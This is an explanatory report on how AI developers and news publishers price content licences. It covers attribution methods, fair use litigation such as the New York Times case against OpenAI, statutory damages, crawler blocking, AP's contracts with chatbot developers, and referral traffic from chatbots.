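The method is expensive because developers have to test different combinations of articles and score the resulting answers. Ten articles have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Developers can save money by testing only a sample, but the result is then an estimate. They also need a scoring method that publishers accept.

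The Shapley value also does not reward original reporting. If one newspaper spends six months on an investigation and another summarises it the next day, the two articles may be equally useful to the model and get equal credit. A contract could add a bonus for the outlet that published first, but the developer would need a reliable way to identify original reporting.

The value of a publisher's articles is much harder to measure when they are used for training, because the model's parameters reflect all of its training text. A direct test would mean training the model again without the publisher's articles and comparing the two versions. Nobody could afford to retrain a large model for every publisher, so Jia and colleagues suggest running small experiments instead. A developer would train small models on samples of a publisher's data, measure how much they improved, and use the results to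 predict the benefit to a large model. Researchers do not yet know whether such predictions hold for different kinds of models and tasks, or how much it would cost to test very large numbers of datasets.

Incomplete records are another obstacle to paying sources for their contribution to training, because a developer has to know where each text came from and what happened to it as engineers filtered and combined the data. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70 percent of which had gaps in their licence information. They propose software that would record the origin and use of data automatically. But developers may be reluctant to share such records because doing so would reveal how they build their models.

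A publisher that can't check the developer's measurements has to trust that the payment is correct, as participants in Google's AI contribution pilot already do. This gives publishers a good reason to prefer a flat fee, even one that has little to do with how useful their journalism is.

### What the two sides bargain over

There is no accepted measure of value, so the two sides have to negotiate. A publisher should accept no less than it expects to lose by signing, including visits from readers who will now get the news from a chatbot. A developer should pay no more than it expects to gain, including better answers and a lower risk of paying damages in court. The cost of the journalism doesn't determine where the price falls between those limits, because a publisher can sell the same archive to both OpenAI and Meta without using any of it up.

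An article's value also depends on what the developer already has. If a chatbot can already retrieve three national newspapers' reports of a speech, a fourth adds little. The only report of a town council meeting may be irreplaceable to people who ask about the meeting, but there may be too few of them for the developer to pay much. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe this dependence on the buyer as one reason data has no standard price. They also point out that free collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, hold down the prices of commercial data. A publisher with a paywalled archive or a fast news feed has more to offer than one whose articles are already in such collections.

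Oderinwale and Kazlauskas identify a further difficulty they call the "verification paradox": a buyer can't judge data without examining it, but examining it gives the buyer a chance to copy it. This is a bigger problem for private archives than for news that anyone can read online, since developers can judge the quality of public news before they negotiate. A publisher could offer a sample of its archive, but the sample may not show how much of the archive is new to the developer.

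Pricing is simpler for books. HarperCollins, News Corp's book publisher, has licensed titles for AI at $5,000 each and split the money equally with authors, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. A standard price per title means nobody has to measure each book's contribution. A standard price per news article would be harder to defend, because a publisher may produce hundreds a day, from short agency reports to long investigations, and a flat rate would reward quantity over quality.

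Publishers and developers can also look to earlier contracts, but most are secret. A developer that has negotiated with twenty publishers knows far more about prices than a publisher negotiating its first contract. AP reportedly had the right to reset its terms if another publisher got a better deal, which was one way to reduce that disadvantage.

The price a publisher negotiates may not affect what its journalists earn. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 of 24 major data deals, covering news and other material, paid the people who created the content. Le Monde is an exception because its journalists secured a 25 percent share of the revenue through their unions.

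## How lawsuits and fair use drive the deals

A developer that copies articles without a contract risks a copyright lawsuit. In the United States, its main defence is fair use. The stronger that defence looks, the less reason developers have to buy a licence and the less publishers can charge for one. American courts haven't settled whether fair use covers copying news articles, so both sides have to guess how judges will rule when they negotiate.

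### The four factors

Judges decide fair use case by case. Federal law lists four factors for them to weigh, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) sets out:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial copying counts against the developer. "Transformative" copying, which has a new purpose or character, counts in its favour.
2. The nature of the work. Factual writing gets less protection than fiction, which is a disadvantage for news publishers.
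3. The amount copied. Training involves copying whole articles, but courts also ask how much of the text reaches the public.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the four fair use factors together rather than counting how many favor each side, and the first and fourth usually matter most.

Under the fourth factor, courts consider whether a copy replaces the original. A scathing review may ruin a novel's sales, but those lost sales don't count because nobody reads the review instead of the novel. Lost sales also don't count if readers only wanted a fact, because copyright doesn't protect facts. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind trial judges in New York, applied this rule in 2015, when it allowed Google to scan millions of books and show short snippets in search results. The court accepted that authors might lose some sales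 because of snippets, but it required a significant effect on the market. Judges also consider markets that the owner could plausibly enter later, what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and how the copying benefits the public.

A news publisher can claim several kinds of harm. Readers may settle for a chatbot's answer instead of opening the article, or cheap AI-written articles may crowd out the publisher's own. The publisher may also lose the fee the developer would have paid for a licence, and the licensing deals are relevant to this last kind of harm.

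### When a deal becomes evidence

Suppose a developer pays one newspaper $5 million to train on its archive and copies a rival's archive without paying. The rival can argue that it lost a similar sum, since the first contract shows that developers pay for this use. A developer's deals, and those of its competitors, could therefore help the publishers it hasn't paid. Book authors suing OpenAI make a similar argument in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which accuses the company of depriving them of payment from an existing licensing market.

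OpenAI (2026) replies in its own motion against the authors that this argument is circular. A copyright owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, and the developer needed none if training is fair use. A court that treats the missing fee as proof of unfair copying has therefore already assumed that the copying was unfair. The argument would also apply to every fair use case, because anyone who relies on fair use could have offered to pay instead.

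The Second Circuit has avoided circular reasoning about lost licence fees by counting them only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In 1994 it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already sold photocopying licences through a shared agency. But in 2006 it allowed a publisher to print small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band, even though the posters' owner sold licences for its images. The court held that owners can't control a transformative market just by selling licences in it.

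How much the deals matter as evidence depends heavily on the first fair use factor. If a judge finds training highly transformative, fees for training probably don't matter. If not, OpenAI's own contracts could hurt its case. OpenAI expects the authors suing it to cite its commercial partnerships and says in a footnote that they change nothing.

Many contracts are imperfect evidence of a market for training rights because they combine those rights with live feeds, paywalled text and permission to show summaries. A developer may also pay partly to avoid a lawsuit. AP's 2023 licence for its archive is better evidence than a contract to show current news in ChatGPT.

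### How judges and the Copyright Office have treated lost fees

The US Copyright Office sided mostly with copyright owners in a May 2025 report. It concluded that where developers can buy training licences, copying without one should count against them under the fourth fair use factor, market harm. Where licensing is impractical, the Office said, there is no working market to harm. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Office described voluntary licensing as still developing and suggested collective approaches if gaps persisted. Courts may consider the report but don't have to follow it.

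A trial judge had gone further that February in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up that had been refused a licence, used summaries of court rulings from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to build a rival research tool. Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the judge found harm both to Westlaw and to a possible market for AI training data. The effect on that potential market "is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools on the summaries.

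The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross on 29 September 2026. It was the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) treats the case as a warning to chatbot developers. But the court called it an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports, and Ross differs from OpenAI in important ways, since its tool didn't write new text and competed directly with the product it had copied. The ruling also doesn't bind judges in New York. Still, publishers can now cite an appeal ruling that rejected fair use for AI training, and argue that a chatbot answering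 questions about the news competes with newspapers much as Ross competed with Westlaw.

Two federal judges in California rejected the lost-fee argument in June 2025, in lawsuits by book authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use and that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to a market for training licences. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that authors aren't entitled to that market and called its existence irrelevant.

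The two judges disagreed about competition from AI-written works. Alsup compared it to competition from schoolchildren who had learned to write well, which copyright doesn't prevent. Chhabria thought that a flood of AI-written books could harm authors even if none of the books copied a protected passage, a theory called market dilution. Meta won because the authors had offered too little evidence of this. Chhabria also rejected lost licensing fees as evidence of harm, but he still wrote that developers would generally need to pay copyright owners for training.

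No appeal court has reviewed the fair use ruling in either Bartz or Kadrey. As of July 2026, Bartz had settled and nobody had brought an early appeal in Kadrey, according to a summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026).

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that collecting pirated copies was not. Anthropic was paying for the way it had obtained the books, so the figure isn't a market price for training. The settlement showed developers that they could win on training and still owe a very large sum.

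### New York Times v. OpenAI

The most important case for news is the one the Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The court now handles it together with suits by the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and eight regional newspapers, including the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune. The plaintiffs assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land.

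The publishers accuse the companies of infringing copyright by gathering articles, training models on them, retrieving them to answer users and reproducing them in the answers. They also accuse OpenAI of removing copyright notices from the text. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide points without a trial when the facts aren't genuinely in dispute.

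OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on the rule that copyright does not protect facts. OpenAI argues that its models learn language patterns and facts about the world from articles, then answer in new words. It also argues that the articles are too old for ChatGPT to have hurt demand for today's news. Two-thirds of the Times works in the case date from before 1981.

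OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT hardly ever repeats an article. Its expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 verbatim copies of text from the publishers' works. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates, so this is strong evidence that ordinary users rarely get copied passages. It doesn't show whether users read ChatGPT's summaries instead of the articles. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and have asked the judge to penalise it, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports.

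OpenAI's second defence for retrieval is that the publishers gave permission by doing nothing. It announced its browsing software in March 2023 and explained how to block it using robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement within days, but the newspaper didn't block the software for nearly a year. OpenAI says it could reasonably infer consent until then. According to Sookman, the judge had already ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that ignoring robots.txt does not break the American law against bypassing technical locks. If OpenAI's argument succeeds, publishers that don't block crawlers in robots.txt may lose claims, even though blocking them there doesn't create a legally protected lock. Publishers would then have good reason to block crawlers before negotiating.

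The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft built commercial substitutes for their journalism, and internal documents help their case. Davies and Guaglione report that Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that its products "are largely substitutive, period". Microsoft recorded click-through rates to Times and Daily News sites that were 83 to 93 percent lower in its Copilot chatbot than in its Bing search engine. People may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a search engine, so these figures don't measure how many visits the publishers lost. OpenAI can also argue that, under the Google Books ruling, drawing away readers who wanted only facts doesn't count against it. But the documents make it harder for either company to claim that chatbots and news sites serve unrelated purposes.

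The publishers also rely on market dilution. They calculate from OpenAI's published prices that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800. The figure does not measure how many readers would choose those articles.

Another part of their motion concerns a dataset of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007. PPC Land reports that OpenAI got it from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes text to researchers, under a licence limited to non-commercial education, research and technology development. As the Bartz settlement shows, a judge could approve of training in general and still hold OpenAI responsible for how it obtained particular copies.

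OpenAI and the New York Times disagree about which earlier rulings apply to their case. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that OpenAI relies on Bartz and Kadrey, while the Times says the authors in those cases failed to show that AI answers competed with their books. The Times also wants the judge to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead of trial judges in California.

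### The government takes OpenAI's side

The Justice Department entered the case on 1 September 2026, three days before the motions. Federal law lets it tell a court about the government's interests even when it isn't a party. The department argued that training is extraordinarily transformative and that the judge should assess it separately from ChatGPT's answers. It reasoned that training can't replace an article because it shows nothing to the public. It also called Chhabria's use of the fourth factor "deeply flawed", pointing out that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked and owed him nothing when her own books competed with his.

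The department also argued against compulsory payment. It said that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, and that most of the money would go to established media companies with large archives. It took no position on whether a licensing system would be practical. It noted that publishers could sell access to live, paywalled and proprietary material even if training is fair use, and that they already do.

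A Times spokesperson said that the administration was siding with trillion-dollar companies against creators whose work they had stolen, and that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" for content (Associated Press, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, called the government's argument muddled. The objection, according to Fischer and Flynn's *DOJ's copyright filing took key agencies by surprise* (2026), is that the Justice Department calls licensing a burden but won't say whether it is feasible. The department's position can be consistent, since a workable licensing system could still slow developers down, but the department offers little evidence of how much.

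The filing also contradicts the Copyright Office's view and came as a surprise to the Office. President Trump dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, in May 2025, and she is challenging the dismissal in court. Judge Stein can ignore the department's statement.

On 29 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, proposed a middle position in a brief supporting neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation considers training the models behind ChatGPT probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably unfair. The distinction fits the fourth factor well, because an answer based on this morning's article can replace a visit to it, while a model trained on an article months ago competes with it much less directly.

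If the judge adopts that distinction, developers would have little legal need to buy training rights but would still need permission for some uses of retrieved articles. A complete win for OpenAI would leave publishers selling mainly convenience, speed and access to text they can keep behind a paywall. If the publishers win on training, they could demand payment for archives that developers copied years ago.

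As of early November, Judge Stein had not ruled. He could decide parts of the case and send others to trial in 2027.

### The price of losing

A developer deciding whether to pay for a licence can compare its price with the expected cost of a lawsuit, which is the possible damages multiplied by the chance of losing. American law lets copyright owners claim "statutory damages" without proving a financial loss. These ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

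At $750 per work, damages for 10.8 million works would total $8.1 billion. If OpenAI thought it had a 20 percent chance of losing, its expected loss would be about $1.6 billion. The 20 percent is an assumption, and the total depends heavily on how the works are counted.

| What counts as a work | Number | Damages at $750 each | Expected loss at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every work asserted | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
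| Works the publishers' experts say were used in training | 6.3 million | $4.7 billion | $945 million |
| Times articles only | 6.03 million | $4.5 billion | $905 million |
| Daily issues of the Times, 1928–2024 | About 35,400 | $27 million | $5 million |

The last row matters because the law treats all the parts of a compilation, such as the articles in a newspaper issue, as one work when it sets statutory damages. The publishers have asked the judge to count each article separately, and they can argue that readers now find articles one at a time online. The Second Circuit has counted a music album as one work but has also allowed separate awards for songs that were sold individually. For the Times alone, counting articles instead of issues would raise the minimum damages by a factor of about 170.

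The registration requirement could reduce the total further. Owners can generally claim statutory damages only for works they registered before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. For other works, they would have to prove their actual losses or the developer's profits from the copying, which is much harder.

The claims have also become narrower. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) found that the Times had failed to state a valid claim against OpenAI for removing copyright notices, although it let other publishers' versions of the claim continue. Rijo mentions two more orders in 2026 that narrowed claims. In their motion for summary judgment, the Times and the regional newspapers seek a ruling only on articles that closely match OpenAI's or Microsoft's copies, and a jury would consider the rest. To count as a close match, a copy must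 contain at least 80 percent of the article's three-word sequences and share a sequence of 16 words with it.

The true figure could also be higher, because the $750 is a minimum. At the $3,000 per book that Anthropic paid, 10.8 million works would cost $32 billion. A judge could also restrict the use of models trained on the articles, which might hurt OpenAI more than damages would. The Justice Department has urged the court to keep any remedy narrow.

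These numbers help explain why the two sides can disagree so widely about a fair price. If each article counts as a separate work, OpenAI's expected loss to the Times is $905 million, and a fee like the one Amazon reportedly pays would be a bargain. If each issue counts as one work, the expected loss is less than one year of that fee, and OpenAI would do better to fight the lawsuit than to buy a license, considering legal risk alone.

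Signing a training deal can also increase a developer's expected losses in court. Suppose one more deal raised OpenAI's chance of losing the whole case from 20 to 21 percent. On damages of $8.1 billion, that extra percentage point would add $81 million to its expected loss, possibly more than the price of the deal. Developers therefore have a reason to describe payments as being for access, display or technical partnership, even when the contract also permits training.

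### Suing and signing

A lawsuit can lead directly to a deal. Folha sued OpenAI in 2025, and their 2026 agreement ended the case. The agreement gave OpenAI a supplier and removed a legal risk. The terms are not public, so it is unclear how much of the payment compensates Folha for past copying.

Lawsuits can also come after licensing talks or deals. CNN sued Perplexity after talks between them failed, although CNN has deals with Meta and Apple. News Corp's Dow Jones and New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024, five months after News Corp signed with OpenAI. When a large publisher signs with one developer and sues another, other developers have an example to follow and know they may be sued if they refuse a deal.

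PPC Land counts three AI companies that the Times has sued and one, Amazon, to which it has licensed content. Amazon's payments help the Times argue that a licensing market exists, which supports its claim against OpenAI. The lawsuit also gives other developers a reason to negotiate. The Times is large enough to afford to combine lawsuits with licensing, but a small newspaper's threat to sue is less believable.

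In February 2025, 14 publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Vox Media and The Guardian, sued Cohere, a Canadian developer that mainly serves businesses. Several of the publishers already had contracts with OpenAI. That November a judge let them pursue a claim that Cohere's summaries followed their articles too closely. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, has sued Google over its search summaries.

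### Can licensing supply enough text?

Matthew Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, argues that no system of licences could supply the text that leading models need. Developers train these models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) written by an enormous number of people. Collective licensing works for music, where a society such as ASCAP can handle millions of rights, but Sag doubts that this approach can handle billions. He accepts that a market is forming for some concentrated, valuable sources, such as Reddit, but says that the deals reported in the news cover a tiny fraction of what developers use.

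If an average article has 1,000 tokens, the 10.8 million works in the Times case contain about 11 billion tokens, or 0.1 percent of a training set of 10 trillion. If a developer paid $20 million for those articles, licensing the whole set at the same rate would cost about $18.5 billion. Most of the other text has no obvious seller, and finding and paying the author of an old forum post could cost far more than the post is worth. OpenAI similarly argues that arranging licences for books would cost far more than the benefit of adding any particular book.

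Publishers can reply that the difficulty of paying everyone doesn't excuse a developer from paying owners who are easy to find. Five groups own all 10.8 million works in the Times case, so five contracts could cover them. News publishers have already signed dozens of deals, and the Copyright Office suggested collective licences for owners who are harder to reach.

Sag is persuasive about the web as a whole but less so about news, because much depends on which market a judge considers. A market for licences to all training text probably can't exist, so unpaid copying can't harm it, but copying could harm the market for large news archives, which already exists at least on a small scale. That answers only the objection that licensing is impractical. If training is transformative enough to be fair use, a developer doesn't owe a fee even to an owner it could easily pay.

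### Rulings outside the United States

Fair use is an American rule, so a win for OpenAI in New York wouldn't protect it elsewhere. European Union law allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out in a form software can read. Developers and copyright owners disagree about how much AI training this covers.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, that storing them in a model's parameters counted as copying, and that the exception for automated analysis didn't apply. A news publisher could use the same reasoning if it showed that a model had memorised its articles, but the low rates of verbatim copying in the Times case suggest that memorisation would be hard to show on a large scale.

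A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain, so the ruling left open whether training on British newspapers in Britain would need a licence.

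In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court how press publishers' rights apply to answers from Google's chatbot, and an Ontario court ruled that it could hear a suit by Canadian news organisations against OpenAI. A developer that sells one chatbot worldwide may find a licence useful even if it expects to win in one country, because a single contract can also cover countries where it might lose.

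## Access to current news and to readers

AI developers would need access to current news even if they won every copyright case. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* explains that Claude has to search the web for recent events such as election results. Some news sites block its crawlers and others have paywalls, but a licensing deal gives the developer access to both.

Publishers want readers as well as fees. They hope people who ask chatbots about the news will follow links to their sites, as search engine users have for more than 20 years.

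### What a contract adds to crawling

Without a contract, a crawler that reaches a paywall often gets only the headline and first few sentences of an article. A chatbot can write an answer from those, but the answer will miss the main finding if the reporter put it further down.

A feed is also faster than a crawler, which has to return to a page to find out whether it has changed. If a crawler visits an election results page every ten minutes, the chatbot's figures can be ten minutes out of date while votes are being counted. A feed can deliver each change as it happens. It can also put the facts into labelled fields, such as the office, each candidate's name and votes, and the time of the latest update. Software can then look up a candidate's total without working out which number on a web page belongs to whom.

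Feeds also help with corrections. If a newspaper reports that a factory fire killed 12 people, then lowers the number to two an hour later, a developer that crawled the first version may keep using it until its crawler comes back. A feed can deliver the corrected article under the same identification number, so the software can replace the old copy. Replacing the copy doesn't fix a model that has already trained on the mistake. Apple and AP did not mention corrections when they announced their contract, so it is unclear whether Apple has to apply them within a set time.

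If the contract includes display rights, the chatbot can also show photographs and long passages with less risk of a lawsuit.

### Blocking crawlers to get a deal

A contract is worth more to a developer that can't get the same articles without one. Publishers therefore have a reason to block crawlers before negotiating.

Blocking became more effective in July 2025, when Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for millions of sites, let publishers block AI crawlers by default. Cloudflare can reject a crawler's requests before they reach the site, whereas robots.txt is only a request that a crawler can ignore. Digiday's *Media Briefing* from that autumn quotes publishers who found AI companies more willing to discuss payment for retrieval after the change. Three publishers said they each had four or five AI licensing partners, but they didn't credit Cloudflare for that number. Amazon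 and Microsoft were also seeking articles for new products at about the same time, so this is only weak evidence that blocking produced deals.

Blocking may also help a publisher in court. Trusted Media Brands, which uses tools from Cloudflare and the start-up TollBit, sets a price for crawlers that want its articles. Jacob Salamon, who runs its business development, told Digiday that if a crawler gets around the barrier, the company can point to those prices when it claims compensation. Some crawlers do get around it. Trusted Media Brands was also holding off on signing contracts because technology companies wanted broader access than it was willing to sell.

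A single publisher usually has little power to force a deal by blocking. If ten newspapers report a minister's resignation and one blocks a chatbot's crawler, the chatbot can still answer from the other nine. If nine block it, the developer depends on the tenth, which can then get all of the links or charge a high price for its articles. Publishers would gain the most by blocking together, but each has a reason to allow crawling while the others block it. An outlet has more bargaining power if it reports facts that nobody else has.

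A publisher loses little by blocking an AI developer's crawlers if the developer's chatbot sends it few readers. In mid-2025 Cloudflare estimated that Anthropic's crawlers requested tens of thousands of pages for every visitor Claude sent to a website, compared with fewer than 20 for Google. The estimate misses some visits from mobile apps, but this omission is far too small to explain the gap. A newspaper that blocked Anthropic gave up almost no audience, but it changed what Claude could cite and, if other publishers did the same, what future models would learn from.

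### The Associated Press

AP has licensed content to more of the large AI developers than almost any other news organisation has, and what it supplies varies considerably from contract to contract.

| Buyer | Announced or reported | What AP supplies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Part of its archive of stories |
| Google | January 2025 | Real-time news for Gemini |
| Microsoft | Autumn 2025 | Content through a pay-per-use marketplace |
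| OpenAI | 2026 | Live vote counts for ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Election-night data for Claude |
| Apple | November 2026 | News for Siri AI |

The AP contract was Google's first of its kind with a news publisher, according to *Google signs deal with AP to deliver up-to-date news* (O'Brien, 2025). Google already runs the world's largest search engine and constantly copies news sites, so it probably paid for a feed because the feed is faster and more reliable than crawling. It may also have wanted legal safety or better relations with publishers.

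AP's vote counts are an even clearer case. The United States has no national authority that publishes results on election night, so AP collects counts from local officials and other sources and adds them up. Vote totals are facts, so any chatbot may repeat them. MediaPost reports that OpenAI still signed an agreement, lasting through the 2028 US elections, to use AP's count. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, ChatGPT shows the live counts after polls close in the United States and Brazil. OpenAI is mainly buying speed and accuracy, and a win on fair use in New York would not make AP's service less useful.

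AP joined Microsoft's marketplace partly to influence how it develops. Kristin Heitmann, AP's chief revenue officer, told Digiday that the project was experimental but that AP wanted "a seat at that table" for itself and its customers.

Newspapers that buy AP's stories may have different interests from AP. AP earns most of its revenue from licensing, so it can do well even if people who read its news in a chatbot never visit its website. A local newspaper that pays for AP stories and sells advertisements beside them loses money when its readers get the same stories from Siri.

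Apple's contract, which AP announced on 30 November, is the broadest of AP's recent deals with chatbot developers. Siri AI can use past and current reporting from Apple's partners, and its answers link to the sources. In Associated Press' *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026), Heitmann said that accurate answers start with factual, independent reporting. AP has an obvious interest in saying so. In late 2024 Apple tested AI-written news summaries that contained errors, according to TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content*, but good articles would not have prevented those errors, because the software was already summarising publishers' own alerts.

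Before the announcement, The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had proposed paying publishers when Siri AI used their content and had discussed a possible budget of at least $100 million, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*. If Apple kept to that plan, AP's income from Siri depends on how often people ask about the news. The audience may be limited at first because Siri AI is still in beta and Apple does not offer it on iPhones in the European Union.

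### Did blocked crawlers bring Anthropic to the table?

Anthropic still had no deals with news publishers in August 2026, when Adweek ran an article headlined *Anthropic Has Never Signed a Licensing Deal, Yet Never Been Sued. Why?* (2026). Media executives said at the time that Anthropic considered its use of publishers' content fair and did not plan to sign licensing deals, according to Ehsan. By early November, Anthropic had signed a deal with AP.

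One explanation is that publishers had restricted Claude's access to news. *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) based on Adweek's report of the deal, says that Claude struggled with questions about current events because it lacked publishers' latest articles, and that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force it to negotiate.

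That describes the publishers' purpose but doesn't establish why Anthropic signed. Publishers were already blocking the crawlers in August, when Anthropic reportedly had no plans to pay. Neither account of Adweek's report names AP among the publishers that blocked Anthropic. Anthropic did not respond to Adweek's questions, and AP did not comment on the record.

Anthropic signed with AP shortly before the midterm elections on 3 November, which explain the timing better. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that on 14 October Anthropic announced that Claude would retrieve the latest official tally when users asked about results. Anthropic named Democracy Works, a nonprofit, as the source of information about how to vote, but the article does not mention AP.

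Anthropic could expect a sudden rise in questions about the election. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51 percent of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a week in late September concerned elections or voting. On Election Day the figure was more than 5 percent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Many of these users wanted to know how to register or where candidates stood, which AP's data would not cover. But a wrong answer about who was winning would have embarrassed Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

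The reported contract is narrow, but it is not entirely clear what Anthropic bought. Ehsan writes that the contract covered election-night "polling data" and that Adweek did not mention results, race calls or AP's archive. IT Home, citing the same Adweek article, writes that Claude could show AP's election results as they came in. IT Home's description fits Anthropic's October plan better, and opinion polls would be of little use once people had voted.

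By blocking its crawlers, publishers may have made Anthropic more willing to pay for content in general. If blocking was the main cause, Anthropic will probably go on to sign with newspapers and magazines that block its crawlers. A contract with a news agency for one night's election data is instead what a developer would sign if it lacked specific information.

### How many people use chatbots for news

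The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed 48 countries and territories for its 2025 Digital News Report and found that 7 percent of people used chatbots for news each week, as did 15 percent of those under 25. AI use has grown a great deal since, so the current figures are probably higher.

Publishers are also losing direct contact with readers for reasons that have little to do with chatbots, and an agreement with Apple or OpenAI won't bring back people who now get their news from short videos. In the Institute's 2026 report, 30 percent of respondents said social media and video platforms were their main source of news, up from 22 percent five years earlier, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple's Siri news fix has a big Gen Z problem*.

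Chatbots can reach many people without sending many of them to a publisher's website. Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimates that ChatGPT sent news sites under a million visits between January and May 2024 and just over 25 million, or about 5 million a month, in the same months of 2025. Over roughly the same period, Similarweb estimates that monthly visits to news sites from search engines fell from a peak of more than 2.3 billion to under 1.7 billion. ChatGPT was sending about 0.3 percent as many visits as search engines, and its growth replaced less than 1 percent of the visits that publishers had lost from search.

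These numbers are more than a year old, and ChatGPT may now send publishers several times as many visits. Even a tenfold increase would bring the total to only 50 million visits a month, far below the 600 million that search engines had stopped sending.

### Whether partner outlets get more clicks

Contracts that promise links to publishers don't guarantee that users will click them. Journalism researcher Courtney Radsch, who co-wrote an Open Markets Institute study of the licensing market, reports in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) that users of AI systems initially clicked through to publishers with contracts much more often than to others. By the last quarter of 2025, this advantage had "essentially evaporated" as click-through rates fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

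Radsch also writes that publishers without contracts still had lower click-through rates, though their rates had fallen by a smaller proportion. Both statements can be true if the remaining difference is small. Suppose, for example, that users clicked on 6 percent of links to partners and 1 percent of links to other publishers. If those rates fell to 1 percent and 0.5 percent, partners would still have twice the click-through rate, but their lead would have shrunk from 5 percentage points to 0.5.

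Even the original advantage may not have come from the contracts. AI developers have mostly signed with famous publishers, and people may be more likely to click a link to a newspaper they recognise. A better test would compare the same outlets before and after they signed, alongside similar outlets that did not sign. Without such a test, a publisher that accepts a lower fee in the hope of more visitors is taking a considerable risk.

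A link can still have some value if nobody clicks it, because the user sees the outlet's name. Publishers may hope that this leads people to visit or subscribe later. That benefit is hard to measure, and a newspaper can't earn advertising revenue from people who don't visit its site.

### Why publishers can't easily refuse Google

Google is a different kind of negotiating partner because most publishers depend on it for readers. It puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results, and its main search crawler collects the pages used for both. A publisher that blocks this crawler disappears from Google Search, while blocking OpenAI's training crawler has no such effect.

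A publisher can use a robots.txt setting called Google-Extended to keep its articles out of training for Gemini models, but the setting does not apply to AI Overviews. A publisher can keep a page's text out of AI Overviews by forbidding Google to show any excerpt from it. Google then shows the page in ordinary results without a description, so fewer people are likely to click on it.

A publisher may wish Google's AI Overviews didn't exist but still be better off allowing them, because refusing can lose it more visits than the summaries do. For example, a hypothetical newspaper gets 400,000 visits a month from Google. It would lose 80,000 if AI Overviews reduced those visits by 20 percent, but 160,000 if it refused the summaries by removing its excerpts and visits fell by 40 percent.

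The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a search results page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits and a link inside the summary on 1 percent. When there was no summary, they clicked a result on 15 percent of visits. Google disputed the study's methods. The comparison is also imperfect because summaries appear more often for simple questions, which people may be able to settle without visiting a site anyway.

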